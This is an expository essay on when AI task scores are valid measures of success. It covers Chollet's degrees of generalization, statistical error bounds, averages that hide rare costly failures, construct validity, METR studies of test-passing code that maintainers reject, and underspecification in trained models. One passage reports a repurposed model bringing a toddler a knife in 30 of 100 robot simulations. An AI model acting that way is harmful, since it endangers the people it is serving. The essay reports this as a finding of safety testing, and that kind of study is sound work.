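# When a task score is a valid measure of AI success, and when behaviour in unplanned situations must be tested

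## What does a task score measure, and what else may be expected of a system?

Researchers judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by task scores. A task score measures how well a system does one specified task under specified conditions. Examples are the share of photographs that an image classifier labels correctly and the share of games that a chess program wins. How much a buyer can learn from a score depends on the system and on what the buyer wants from it. A program that sorts lists is a very different case from a robot whose owner will ask it to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

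An engineer can establish nearly everything a buyer needs to know about the sorting program before it is sold. The task has a complete description, every possible input is a list, and a proof can show that the output is correct for all of them. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), a survey of how the field tests its systems, calls this "white-box" evaluation, in which the evaluator analyses the code instead of observing the program's behaviour. If the answer has to be perfect, the only scores left to report are how long the program takes and how much memory it uses.

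No such proof is possible for the robot, because nobody can list every kitchen it might work in. Someone has to test it and count how often it succeeds. If it makes coffee in 45 of 50 attempts, that is a respectable score, but the buyer still does not know whether the attempts took place in fifty kitchens or in one, or whether a failure meant a cold cup or a flooded counter.

### What goes into a score

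François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats a task as something that produces situations, accepts a response to each and scores the response. In chess, each situation is a board position and the response is a move. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items or simulated environments, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems.

Most current systems learn from examples, which their makers divide into training data and test data. The system learns from the training data, and the makers hold back the test data to score it on cases it has not met. In Chollet's formal scheme, the system revises itself in response to feedback during training, and is then frozen and evaluated on a new series of situations. He warns that the system is frozen for measurement, since a system in use may keep adjusting. A system's conditions of use are the inputs, surroundings, users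 and stakes it meets in the world.

Hernández-Orallo gives the arithmetic behind most scores. Let M be the set of problems that make up the task, p(μ) the share of the mix that problem μ takes up, and R(π, μ) the result that system π can expect on that problem. The average score is then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · R(π, μ)

with the sum running over every μ in M. The p in this formula is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee robot succeeds nine times in ten in kitchens with a capsule machine and twice in ten in kitchens with a stovetop pot. A test in which 80% of the kitchens have capsule machines gives it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. In a town where 80% of the kitchens have stovetop pots, the same robot would score 0.34. Neither number is wrong. An evaluator could also report the worst case, 0.2, and Hernández-Orallo notes that this choice is harder to satisfy with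 good results on many easy problems and poor ones on the difficult problems. In a game the opponents take the place of the problems, so a win rate is only as informative as the list of opponents behind it.

### When the score is enough

Chollet writes that task performance is an appropriate measure of success "if and only if" people want the system only to do the task as its makers first specified it, so that the measure captures exactly what they expect. His example is somebody who wants only a chess-playing machine. The sorting program also meets this condition.

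Whether a task score is a valid measure of success depends on what people want from the system as well as on the system itself. A chess program that satisfies a chess player will disappoint a researcher who hopes to learn from it how thinking works. Chollet observes that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor the know-how carried over to anything except similar board games.

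Chollet calls the score deficient when people want more than the specified task, and he names three such needs. The first is autonomy, which means handling situations that the system's creator did not plan for. The coffee robot needs it when the owner's cat is asleep on the only free part of the worktop. The second is adaptation, which means keeping up with changes in the task or its surroundings without further human help. A spam filter needs it when senders change their wording overnight and no engineer is on duty to retrain it. The third is repurposing, which means using the system for a task other than the one it was made for.

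*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of repurposed models in six everyday scenarios. The five Claude models tested are general-purpose text and image models that Anthropic did not build specifically for robots. They behaved well almost every time when the scenarios were written hypotheticals. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The experiments were designed to bring out failures, so the 30% is not an estimate of what would happen in real homes. But someone who saw only the written results would have expected a much safer robot.

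### Degrees of generalization

All three needs involve something new, and how new it is can vary. Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those a system has encountered before, and distinguishes four degrees of it.

Some systems face no uncertainty, so they neither show nor need generalization. A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible board already covers any position it could meet, and a sorting program with a proof of correctness will sort any list. Local generalization is the ability to handle new inputs from a familiar source, given training examples that cover that source densely. Chollet's example is an image classifier that trains on many labelled 150-by-150-pixel pictures of cats and dogs, then tells cats from dogs in new pictures from the same source.

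Broad generalization is a system's ability to handle a whole category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. It amounts to human-level ability in one area of activity, such as driving or housework. Chollet's examples are a car that needs no human driver under any conditions ("level 5" on the industry's scale) and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test he credits to Apple co-founder Wozniak. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. People can do this, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside living things.

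The most important distinction for testing is between local and broad generalization, which Chollet associates with "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" respectively. The makers of the cat-and-dog classifier do not know which cat will turn up next, but they know that it will be some cat in some light, and they can collect thousands of examples. Such differences, which makers foresee and can sample or simulate, are anticipated variation. An unplanned situation is one that neither the training nor the design provided for, and makers cannot sample such situations in advance because they have not thought of them.

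In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a situation was unplanned. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* presents a robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, it looks for a mug by working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. The mechanisms were new to the robot, but the engineers knew that drawers open in different ways. Chollet uses a separate term, developer-aware generalization, for success in situations that are new to the developers as well. His set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to measure this.

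Chollet also calls local generalization "robustness" and broad generalization "flexibility". In his usage, a robust system copes with anticipated variation but may fail at everything else. Ordinary usage is looser, so from here on "robustness" means keeping up performance when conditions change, and each claim about it will specify whether the change is anticipated variation or an unplanned situation. "Flexibility" keeps Chollet's meaning, which is handling a broad range of tasks and settings, including unforeseen ones, without further human help.

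In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. Household robots have advanced since then. Making coffee is itself within reach. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes a wheeled robot named Memo that fills a filter with ground coffee, tamps it, locks it into an espresso machine and hands over the cup. The same article calls adaptability the most formidable challenge in domestic robotics. The best-documented attempt to meet that challenge comes from the Californian company Figure. In September 2026 it published a trial in which its humanoid robots worked in 30 homes that were not used in their training, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of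 trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that they have not yet been independently peer reviewed.

On Chollet's scale, the 56% mostly measures how well the robots handled variation that could be anticipated, though over a far wider range than in pictures of cats. The homes and towels were new, but Figure chose the three tasks beforehand and trained the robots on them elsewhere, and anyone could expect beds to differ in height and towels in size. Some trials may well have contained a real surprise, but their results can't be separated from the rest in a single completion rate.

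HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and Caltech, shows a kind of behaviour closer to flexibility, but the evidence for it is much thinner. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which the company advertises mainly for operating computers, directs a small humanoid robot. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how the robot explored a kitchen it had not seen before and found a person's pills in a drawer without being told where to look. If a grip keeps failing, the robot reports the problem and the model makes a new plan. So far the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

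### Two definitions of AI

The disagreement about what to measure is older than these robots. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On that definition, evaluating a machine means checking how well it does those things. John McCarthy, who named the field, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, which calls for a different test.

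Hernández-Orallo compares the two and finds that most research has followed Minsky, with the odd result that machines came to solve the tasks without being intelligent. He considers this one reason for AI's success, since a system designed for one function performs it more predictably than a person would. It also makes it less clear what a score measures, because a specialised system contains so much of its designers' knowledge that an evaluator who scores the system is partly scoring them. For example, he suggests one could say that it was Deep Blue's research team that defeated Kasparov.

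To make the contrast clear, Hernández-Orallo offered another definition of AI, as the effort to build machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet cites this as a paraphrase of McCarthy, but Hernández-Orallo presented it as going beyond McCarthy's wording because it drops the word "intelligence".

Each view of the field has its own style of testing. Task-oriented evaluation, in Hernández-Orallo's terms, suits specialised systems, and he considers it the right kind for applications in engineering and medicine. Ability-oriented evaluation suits assistants, household robots and other systems that people will use for jobs nobody has listed in advance. A buyer of such a system wants to know whether it can reason or learn from examples, and evaluators have to infer these abilities, whereas they can observe a score directly. High scores on separate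 tasks do not establish a general ability. Hernández-Orallo imagines a robot that recognises whether it is facing a chessboard or a bridge table and switches to the appropriate program. It could score highly at both games and still be unable to play a third.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the pair newer names, performance-oriented and capability-oriented, and illustrates them with mazes. A performance-oriented evaluator reports how well a system did on the mazes in the test. A capability-oriented evaluator looks at how demanding each maze was and tries to estimate a "maze solving ability" that would also explain results on other mazes.

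*Just aware enough* (2026) grants that the division between specialised and general systems is intuitively appealing, but objects that it "does not map neatly onto artificial systems in practice". It also warns that evaluators who take task tests as sufficient by default may end up looking at isolated successes. This is a strong objection to any rule that assigns tests by sorting systems into specialised and general ones. A hospital might use a general-purpose language model only to send incoming letters to the right department, and could then learn most of what it wants to know from the model's score on a good sample of those letters. Chollet's condition handles this case better because it depends on what people expect of the system. If the hospital later lets patients ask the same model anything, the score on the letters will no longer be enough.

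## Under what conditions is a task score enough?

Read literally, Chollet's "if and only if" is close to a tautology, because it means only that a measure is right when it measures the right thing. A hospital manager who learns that the letter-routing model scored 98.9% still doesn't know whether to rely on it.

The condition becomes useful when the manager splits it into smaller ones that could turn out to be false. For the hospital there are at least six:

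1. Routing letters is all that the hospital wants from the model.
2. The score covers everything that matters about the routing. If some letters have to arrive within the hour, a count of correct departments leaves out the delay.
3. The test letters come from the same mix as the letters that will arrive in use.
4. That mix, and the correct answers, stay the same for as long as the hospital relies on the score.
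5. Averaging is fair to the costs of failure: either all errors cost about the same, or the score weights them by cost.
6. Somebody else deals with the letters that the model cannot handle.

The manager can check all of these conditions. She can find out what the departments use the model for, compare this month's letters with the test letters, and look up what happened the last time a letter went astray.

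Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a general form for such arguments from psychological testing:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the desired inference. For the hospital, A consists of the six conditions. The measurement and the assumptions together logically imply the inference, but each assumption needs its own evidence that it holds in this hospital. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference, listing the conditions that would make it valid, gathering evidence for and against them, and then narrowing the inference to fit that evidence. Many imperfect scores can support a narrower inference. If all the test letters came from the day clinic, the manager can still use the result for letters from that clinic.

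### Tasks that need no sample

The conditions are easiest to meet when an engineer can cover every possible case. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, and each is empty or holds an X or an O, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. The rules exclude most of these, and a tester can check the rest one by one. The test then doesn't rely on a representative sample, and no exceptions are left for anyone else to handle. For a sorting program, a proof of correctness can cover every case instead.

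Even a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification covers everything the buyer wants. Suppose an engineer proves only that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification. The engineer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A bank that sorts payments by date may also want payments from the same day to stay in their original order. Many correct sorting programs don't preserve that order, and the bank will find out only if it thinks to ask.

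### What a random sample can guarantee

A hospital's evaluators cannot list every letter it might receive, so they have to sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, the model's average error on the test set, from the expected error, its average error over an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, each case is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough cases.

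How many are enough is a matter of arithmetic. Let n be the number of test letters, p the model's true success rate and p̂ the success rate in the test. Suppose the model routes 98.9% of 10,000 letters correctly. The standard error, which measures how much such a score varies from one random sample to the next, is approximately

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.989 × 0.011 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or a tenth of a percentage point. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true rate, so the true rate probably lies between 98.7% and 99.1%. This calculation relies on an approximation that becomes poor for small samples and very rare errors. Hoeffding's inequality does without it:

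P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.0136. So whatever the true success rate is, there is at most a 5% chance that the score is off by 1.4 percentage points or more. This margin is wider than the one from the standard error because it has to hold for every possible success rate.

The bound makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it applies to a neural network that no one understands as well as to a list of hand-written rules. This is the main reason task scores are so useful. Whether the bound holds depends on how the letters were sampled. If a clinic sent 3,000 copies of the same form in the test month, the hospital's 10,000 letters are not independent. If the letters all date from a year when the hospital had no children's ward, even ten million of them would give a very precise estimate only for a hospital without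 one.

Developers can also spoil the guarantee by using the test set too often. If they choose 1,000 models before seeing any test results, the error margin grows only from 1.4 points for a single model to 2.3 points for all of them at once. Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its test score is worse. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this does not always invalidate the inference, but it may make the error bounds much wider, and developers then need a larger test set.

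Researchers often collect a large dataset and split it at random into training and test data. The split makes the test data resemble the training data, but Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, warn that it does not ensure that a benchmark covers the range of problems a system will face. Many different models may also score equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification.

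A guarantee that was sound when the evaluators issued it may not stay sound. If the hospital merges two departments, the correct answers for some letters change, even though the letters are the same. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists three causes: the items become too easy for newer models, the facts behind the questions go out of date, and the questions leak into training data. By 2023, one set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

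### What an average hides

Even if the sample is perfect and nothing changes, the average can still mislead the manager, because some routing errors do much more harm than others. A misrouted billing query causes a day's delay. But one letter in 1,000 is of a kind that the model's makers never thought of, such as a manufacturer's warning that an implanted device may fail, and losing one of those does 1,000 times as much harm. The table compares two models using invented figures, with the harm from an ordinary error counted as 1.

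| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on planned letters (999 in 1,000) | 99% | 98% |
| Correct on unplanned letters (1 in 1,000) | 20% | 90% |
| Task score | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Expected loss per letter from planned letters | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss per letter from unplanned letters | 0.80 | 0.10 |

For Model A, the score is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.989. The expected loss from unplanned letters is 0.001 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 0.8 per letter, compared with about 0.01 from planned letters. Nearly all the expected loss comes from unplanned letters, which barely affect the score. Model A ranks above Model B by score, even though its total expected loss is almost seven times as high.

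The manager could average the costs instead of the errors. This is the right quantity to measure, but a test of 10,000 letters measures it poorly. Such a test contains about ten unplanned letters, of which Model A gets about eight wrong, so one or two more or fewer failures change the result a lot. The standard error of the average cost is about 0.28, so an estimate of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. Hoeffding's bound gives an even wider margin, which grows in proportion to the largest possible cost. With costs up to 1,000, the margin is nearly 14, far more than the average cost itself. A sample large enough to measure the success rate can therefore be much too small to measure the average cost, and the shortage becomes severe for very rare failures such as fatal car crashes.

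The test may also well contain no unplanned letters. If its makers built it from the kinds of letters they had thought of, Model A scores 99.0% instead of 98.9%. The difference is smaller than one standard error, so nobody would notice from the score that the unplanned letters were missing.

Average scores have concealed differences of this kind in real systems. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another example, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six human radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital that replaced its radiologists because of the system's better average would have caught some cancers they missed but missed others they would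 have found, so it might have had good reason to use both.

An average across tasks also depends on a judgement about how much each task matters. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, has an overall score that gives understanding sports the same weight as causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues accept averages because they make comparison easy, but recommend also publishing results for separate kinds of cases and for every test item, so that others can make their own breakdowns. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the same case three years later, and its team has built an archive, OpenEval, of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items.

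Such an archive would have helped with the faces, since people could have labelled them by skin type afterwards. It would help less with the device warning, because a breakdown can show how a model does on unusual items only if the test includes some. Burnell and colleagues also caution that small groups of items can easily differ by chance.

### Somebody to handle the exceptions

It may be enough for the hospital's model to recognise unplanned letters and pass them to a clerk, rather than handle them itself. Suppose that Model A sends 1% of all letters to the clerk, that these include nine in ten of the unplanned letters it would otherwise have lost, and that the clerk makes no mistakes. The expected loss from unplanned letters falls from 0.8 to 0.08 per letter, and the clerk has to read 100 letters out of every 10,000. This would be well worth the clerk's time, but the 98.9% score doesn't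 show whether the hospital would get this result. To find out, evaluators have to measure which letters the model passes on and what the clerk does with them.

They also have to measure the two together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence for each step from a score to a decision does not automatically amount to evidence for the whole chain. In his notation, with Warr(C) meaning that inference C has enough support for its intended use,

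Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that makes the first step and then the second. A benchmark may establish how well a language model answers legal questions when the relevant text is supplied. Another study may establish that lawyers improve the memos drafted by a search-assisted product. Both can be sound, but they concern different systems, tasks and outcomes, and adding them together does not show that lawyers will catch the first model's errors. In the hospital's case, clerks who caught most errors in a trial where one letter in twenty was wrong may be less watchful when the rate is one in a hundred.

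Reynolds gives a case where the missing link mattered in practice. Companies that sell legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, because the tools were built to consult real documents. Independent researchers found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries in a preregistered evaluation. Consulting real documents was a reason to expect fewer hallucinations, but only testing the finished product could show how many remained.

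### Wider claims need more evidence

So far the hospital has tested the model on the letters it wanted to know about. People often want to conclude much more from a score. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which deals mainly with automated driving, recommends that evaluators of systems in use start from the claim a measurement is meant to support, along with the claim's conditions and assumptions. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this.

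Whether a task score is enough depends first on whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something evaluators can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A construct is an abstract quality they must infer, such as mathematical reasoning. For example, suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. One could claim that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook accurately, which is a claim about a criterion. One could also claim that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning, which is a claim about a construct.

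The claim about the textbook is modest, because the two kinds of problem call for overlapping techniques, and anyone can check it by giving the system some questions from the book. The claim about reasoning goes much further. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad results provide little evidence about those. The same 15 correct answers out of 20 can therefore support one claim well and another poorly. Salaudeen and colleagues define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score, so calling a test valid makes little sense without naming the interpretation.

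They distinguish five kinds of validity, which the table applies to the claim about reasoning.

| Validity | What evaluators have to show | For the Olympiad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the relevant cases | The problems cover enough of what reasoning involves |
| Criterion | The score agrees with an accepted standard or predicts a later outcome | Accuracy predicts results on other tests of reasoning |
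| Construct | The test measures the intended quality and nothing else | The problems require all the parts of reasoning, and only those |
| External | The result carries over to other settings | Success carries over to problems in other formats |
| Consequential | Use of the score has acceptable effects | Developers who aim for the Olympiad do not neglect other skills |

The further a claim goes beyond what evaluators measured, the more evidence it needs. When they measure exactly what they claim, construct and criterion validity need no separate evidence. They still have to show that the test covers the relevant content and, if the system will work in a different setting, that the results hold there. This is Chollet's favourable case in the vocabulary of psychological testing. If the claim concerns a different criterion, evaluators also need evidence that the test score predicts it. If it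 concerns a construct, they need all five kinds of evidence, including evidence that the score rises and falls with other measures of the same quality and does not merely follow something else, such as memorised knowledge.

Adding more items of the same sort to a test does not help to support a wider claim. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that people have examined so far is green. It is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if people examine them before a certain date and blue if they examine them only afterwards. All the observations fit both descriptions, but the two imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a run of correct answers to legal questions fits both "reasons well about law" and "recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources". Another 10,000 questions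 of the same kind would reduce the standard error but would not show which description is right. To find out, evaluators have to change something that would affect performance under one description but not the other, for instance by asking about a law that came into force last week. According to Reynolds, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks.

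Salaudeen and colleagues also require stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim that a system can reason well enough to sort emergency patients needs strict conditions and independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games needs less. This is sensible but leaves much to judgement. They call their ratings of validity subjective, and they concede that AI research mostly lacks an agreed account of how constructs such as reasoning relate to each other and to observable results. Two careful reviewers could apply the method to the same score and disagree about whether it is enough, though they would know which piece of evidence they disagreed about.

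### When the metric misses part of a fixed task

The three needs Chollet names all involve something new. A score can also be insufficient when the task stays as specified and nothing surprising happens. The clearest measurements of this come from software engineering, because people can run automatic tests on a piece of code and also judge it themselves.

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review on a small set of coding tasks. An agent based on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points), the agent's code passed all the tests that the original developers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that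 a project could have accepted without changes.

Only four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or faulty documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four acceptable. The projects have unusually high standards, the agent had only basic tools, and the reviewers were not the people who maintain the projects, so the agent might have done better under other conditions.

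A larger study, METR (2026), avoided some of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automatic tests decide whether an agent has fixed the problem. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions by five models, covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. Since reviewers are evidently inconsistent, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

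After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Some objections were to style. Other submissions broke something else in the project or did not solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed part of the task even on a narrow reading of it.

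METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the automatic tests, and it checked that assumption on only 27 issues. Even so, passing 60% of the tests does not show that a model can resolve 60% of real issues without help.

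An automatic test can be a better measure of success than human approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes that coding agents proposed for slow software. Projects accepted 41% of the agents' fixes, compared with 80% of those by people. But when the researchers measured 30 accepted fixes, only 18 delivered the improvement they were looking for, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the fix worked. The reviewers would have judged the fixes better by comparing the running time before and after each change.

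These results also help with the other half of Chollet's biconditional. The score is enough when all six conditions hold, but "only if" is too strong, because a score can predict something it does not measure. Salaudeen and colleagues allow for this. If Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on textbook algebra, a buyer who cares about algebra can use the Olympiad score without deciding what mathematical reasoning is. A task score could likewise be enough for someone who wants more than the task, as long as there is evidence that success on the task predicts the rest.

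The software studies gave little sign that passing the tests went with better work in other respects. In the 2025 study, 75% of the submissions that passed the tests had formatting problems, compared with 73% of those that failed, but only four submissions passed, so the comparison is weak. In the 2026 study, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures of success, at about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. GPT-5 came second by the tests, at 39 minutes, but its estimate was only 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers, the same as the oldest model in the study. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones. Even so, a project that chose GPT-5 for its test results could have had to send back a lot of its code.

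## Why can a system with a high score fail in conditions the test did not sample?

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in testing and the mix in use. When one occurs, the error margins in the hospital example no longer hold, but the model may still do well. A clerk who learned to sort letters at one hospital would probably manage at the next, but whether a model would manage depends on which patterns in the training letters it learned to use. The test score may not show which patterns those are.

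### Many models fit the same data

Suppose every letter about a heart patient in the hospital's collection is on the cardiology clinic's blue letterhead. One model might recognise these letters by their wording and another by the colour. Both would route every heart letter in the test set correctly, because the test letters come from the same collection. The difference would appear only when a family doctor wrote about a heart patient on plain paper and the model that relied on colour misrouted the letter.

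D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made this problem, underspecification, widely visible across several fields. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows approximately exponentially at the rate

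β − 1/D

Case counts from those weeks determine this difference but not β and D separately. With invented numbers, β = 1.2 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. The largest share of the population ill at the same time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is about 1.5% in the first version and 48% in the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the fitting procedure started from a guess for D, and different guesses led to very different forecasts.

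A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. Training typically starts them at random values and adjusts them step by step until the errors on the training data are small. Engineers arbitrarily pick a number called the random seed, which determines the random choices. Two runs with different seeds can therefore produce different models, just as two guesses for D led to different forecasts. If both score equally well on the test, the engineers have no reason to prefer either.

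### Contracts and stress tests

To find out which patterns a model uses, testers first have to write down how they expect it to behave. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. An ordinary test score supports one contract, about average performance on further cases from the same source. The hospital might want other contracts, such as one stating that a letter goes to the same department whatever paper it is on. A stress test checks one such expectation on inputs that testers choose to test it.

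Testers can do this in several ways. In a shifted evaluation, they measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as letters from another hospital. In a contrastive evaluation, they alter one detail of an input, such as the colour of the letterhead, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. In a stratified evaluation, they divide an ordinary test set into groups and compare the results, as researchers did when they broke down the face classifier's errors by skin type and sex.

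All of these require somebody to think of the letterhead first, so they test only anticipated variation.

### What happened when only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only something arbitrary between runs. They confirmed that the test scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests. In the experiments on photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger image collection. The BiT copies differed in their seeds and in the method for drawing some of the starting values.

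All copies learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The shifted evaluations used ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as blur to the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy at the strongest level of distortion, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

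| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Most of the loss in accuracy is common to all the copies. On pixelated photographs, ResNet-50 loses 56 percentage points on average, and no choice of seed would recover much of that. Underspecification shows in the spread between copies, which is more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Copies that scored slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on distorted ones, so an engineer could not have picked the best copy by its test score. When models differ widely in ordinary accuracy, the more accurate ones also tend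 to do better on shifted images. The larger model does better in every row, but its copies still vary much more on some distortions than on ordinary photographs.

Changing only the seed probably understates the problem. Engineers make many other choices for convenience, such as how quickly training adjusts the network, and D'Amour and colleagues expect varying those too would reveal many more models with equal scores.

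They found a similar effect in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, which used images from four types of camera. Results varied more between models on 287 images from a fifth type than on the ordinary test set of 3,712 images, and the smaller sample does not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A clinic that switched to the new camera could not have known from the ordinary test score whether it had the more reliable of the two.

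The evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten models with different starting values varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but only one of the four groups the researchers checked showed more variation than chance would easily produce (p = 0.03). They call this result exploratory.

Text models with similar scores varied too. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and the correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all of them. A contrastive test then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with matching sentences about a man and a woman. In some versions of BERT, the link between occupation and gender followed American employment statistics closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3.

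In the last case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 American patients. The models had similar scores. Doctors order more blood tests for patients they are worried about, so a model can predict the injury from the time and number of tests without any information about the kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, the models' performance fell by different amounts. Two models that differed only in their random seeds changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. The timing of tests does contain some medical information, so the changes might have slightly affected even a perfect model. But another model, trained without the time stamps, scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the models did not need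 time stamps to reach that score.

A stress-test result therefore applies to one trained model and may not hold for others trained from the same design. If a hospital retrains its model and gets the same test score as before, it still has to repeat the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues also found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so a model that handles spelling mistakes may not handle negations.

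### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In these experiments the test score didn't distinguish better models from worse ones. A worse model can also score higher than a better one. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the collected photographs, so a model that used them would score higher than one that used only the skin's appearance. But a patient no doctor has examined has no such marks. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model uses a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but not reliably elsewhere.

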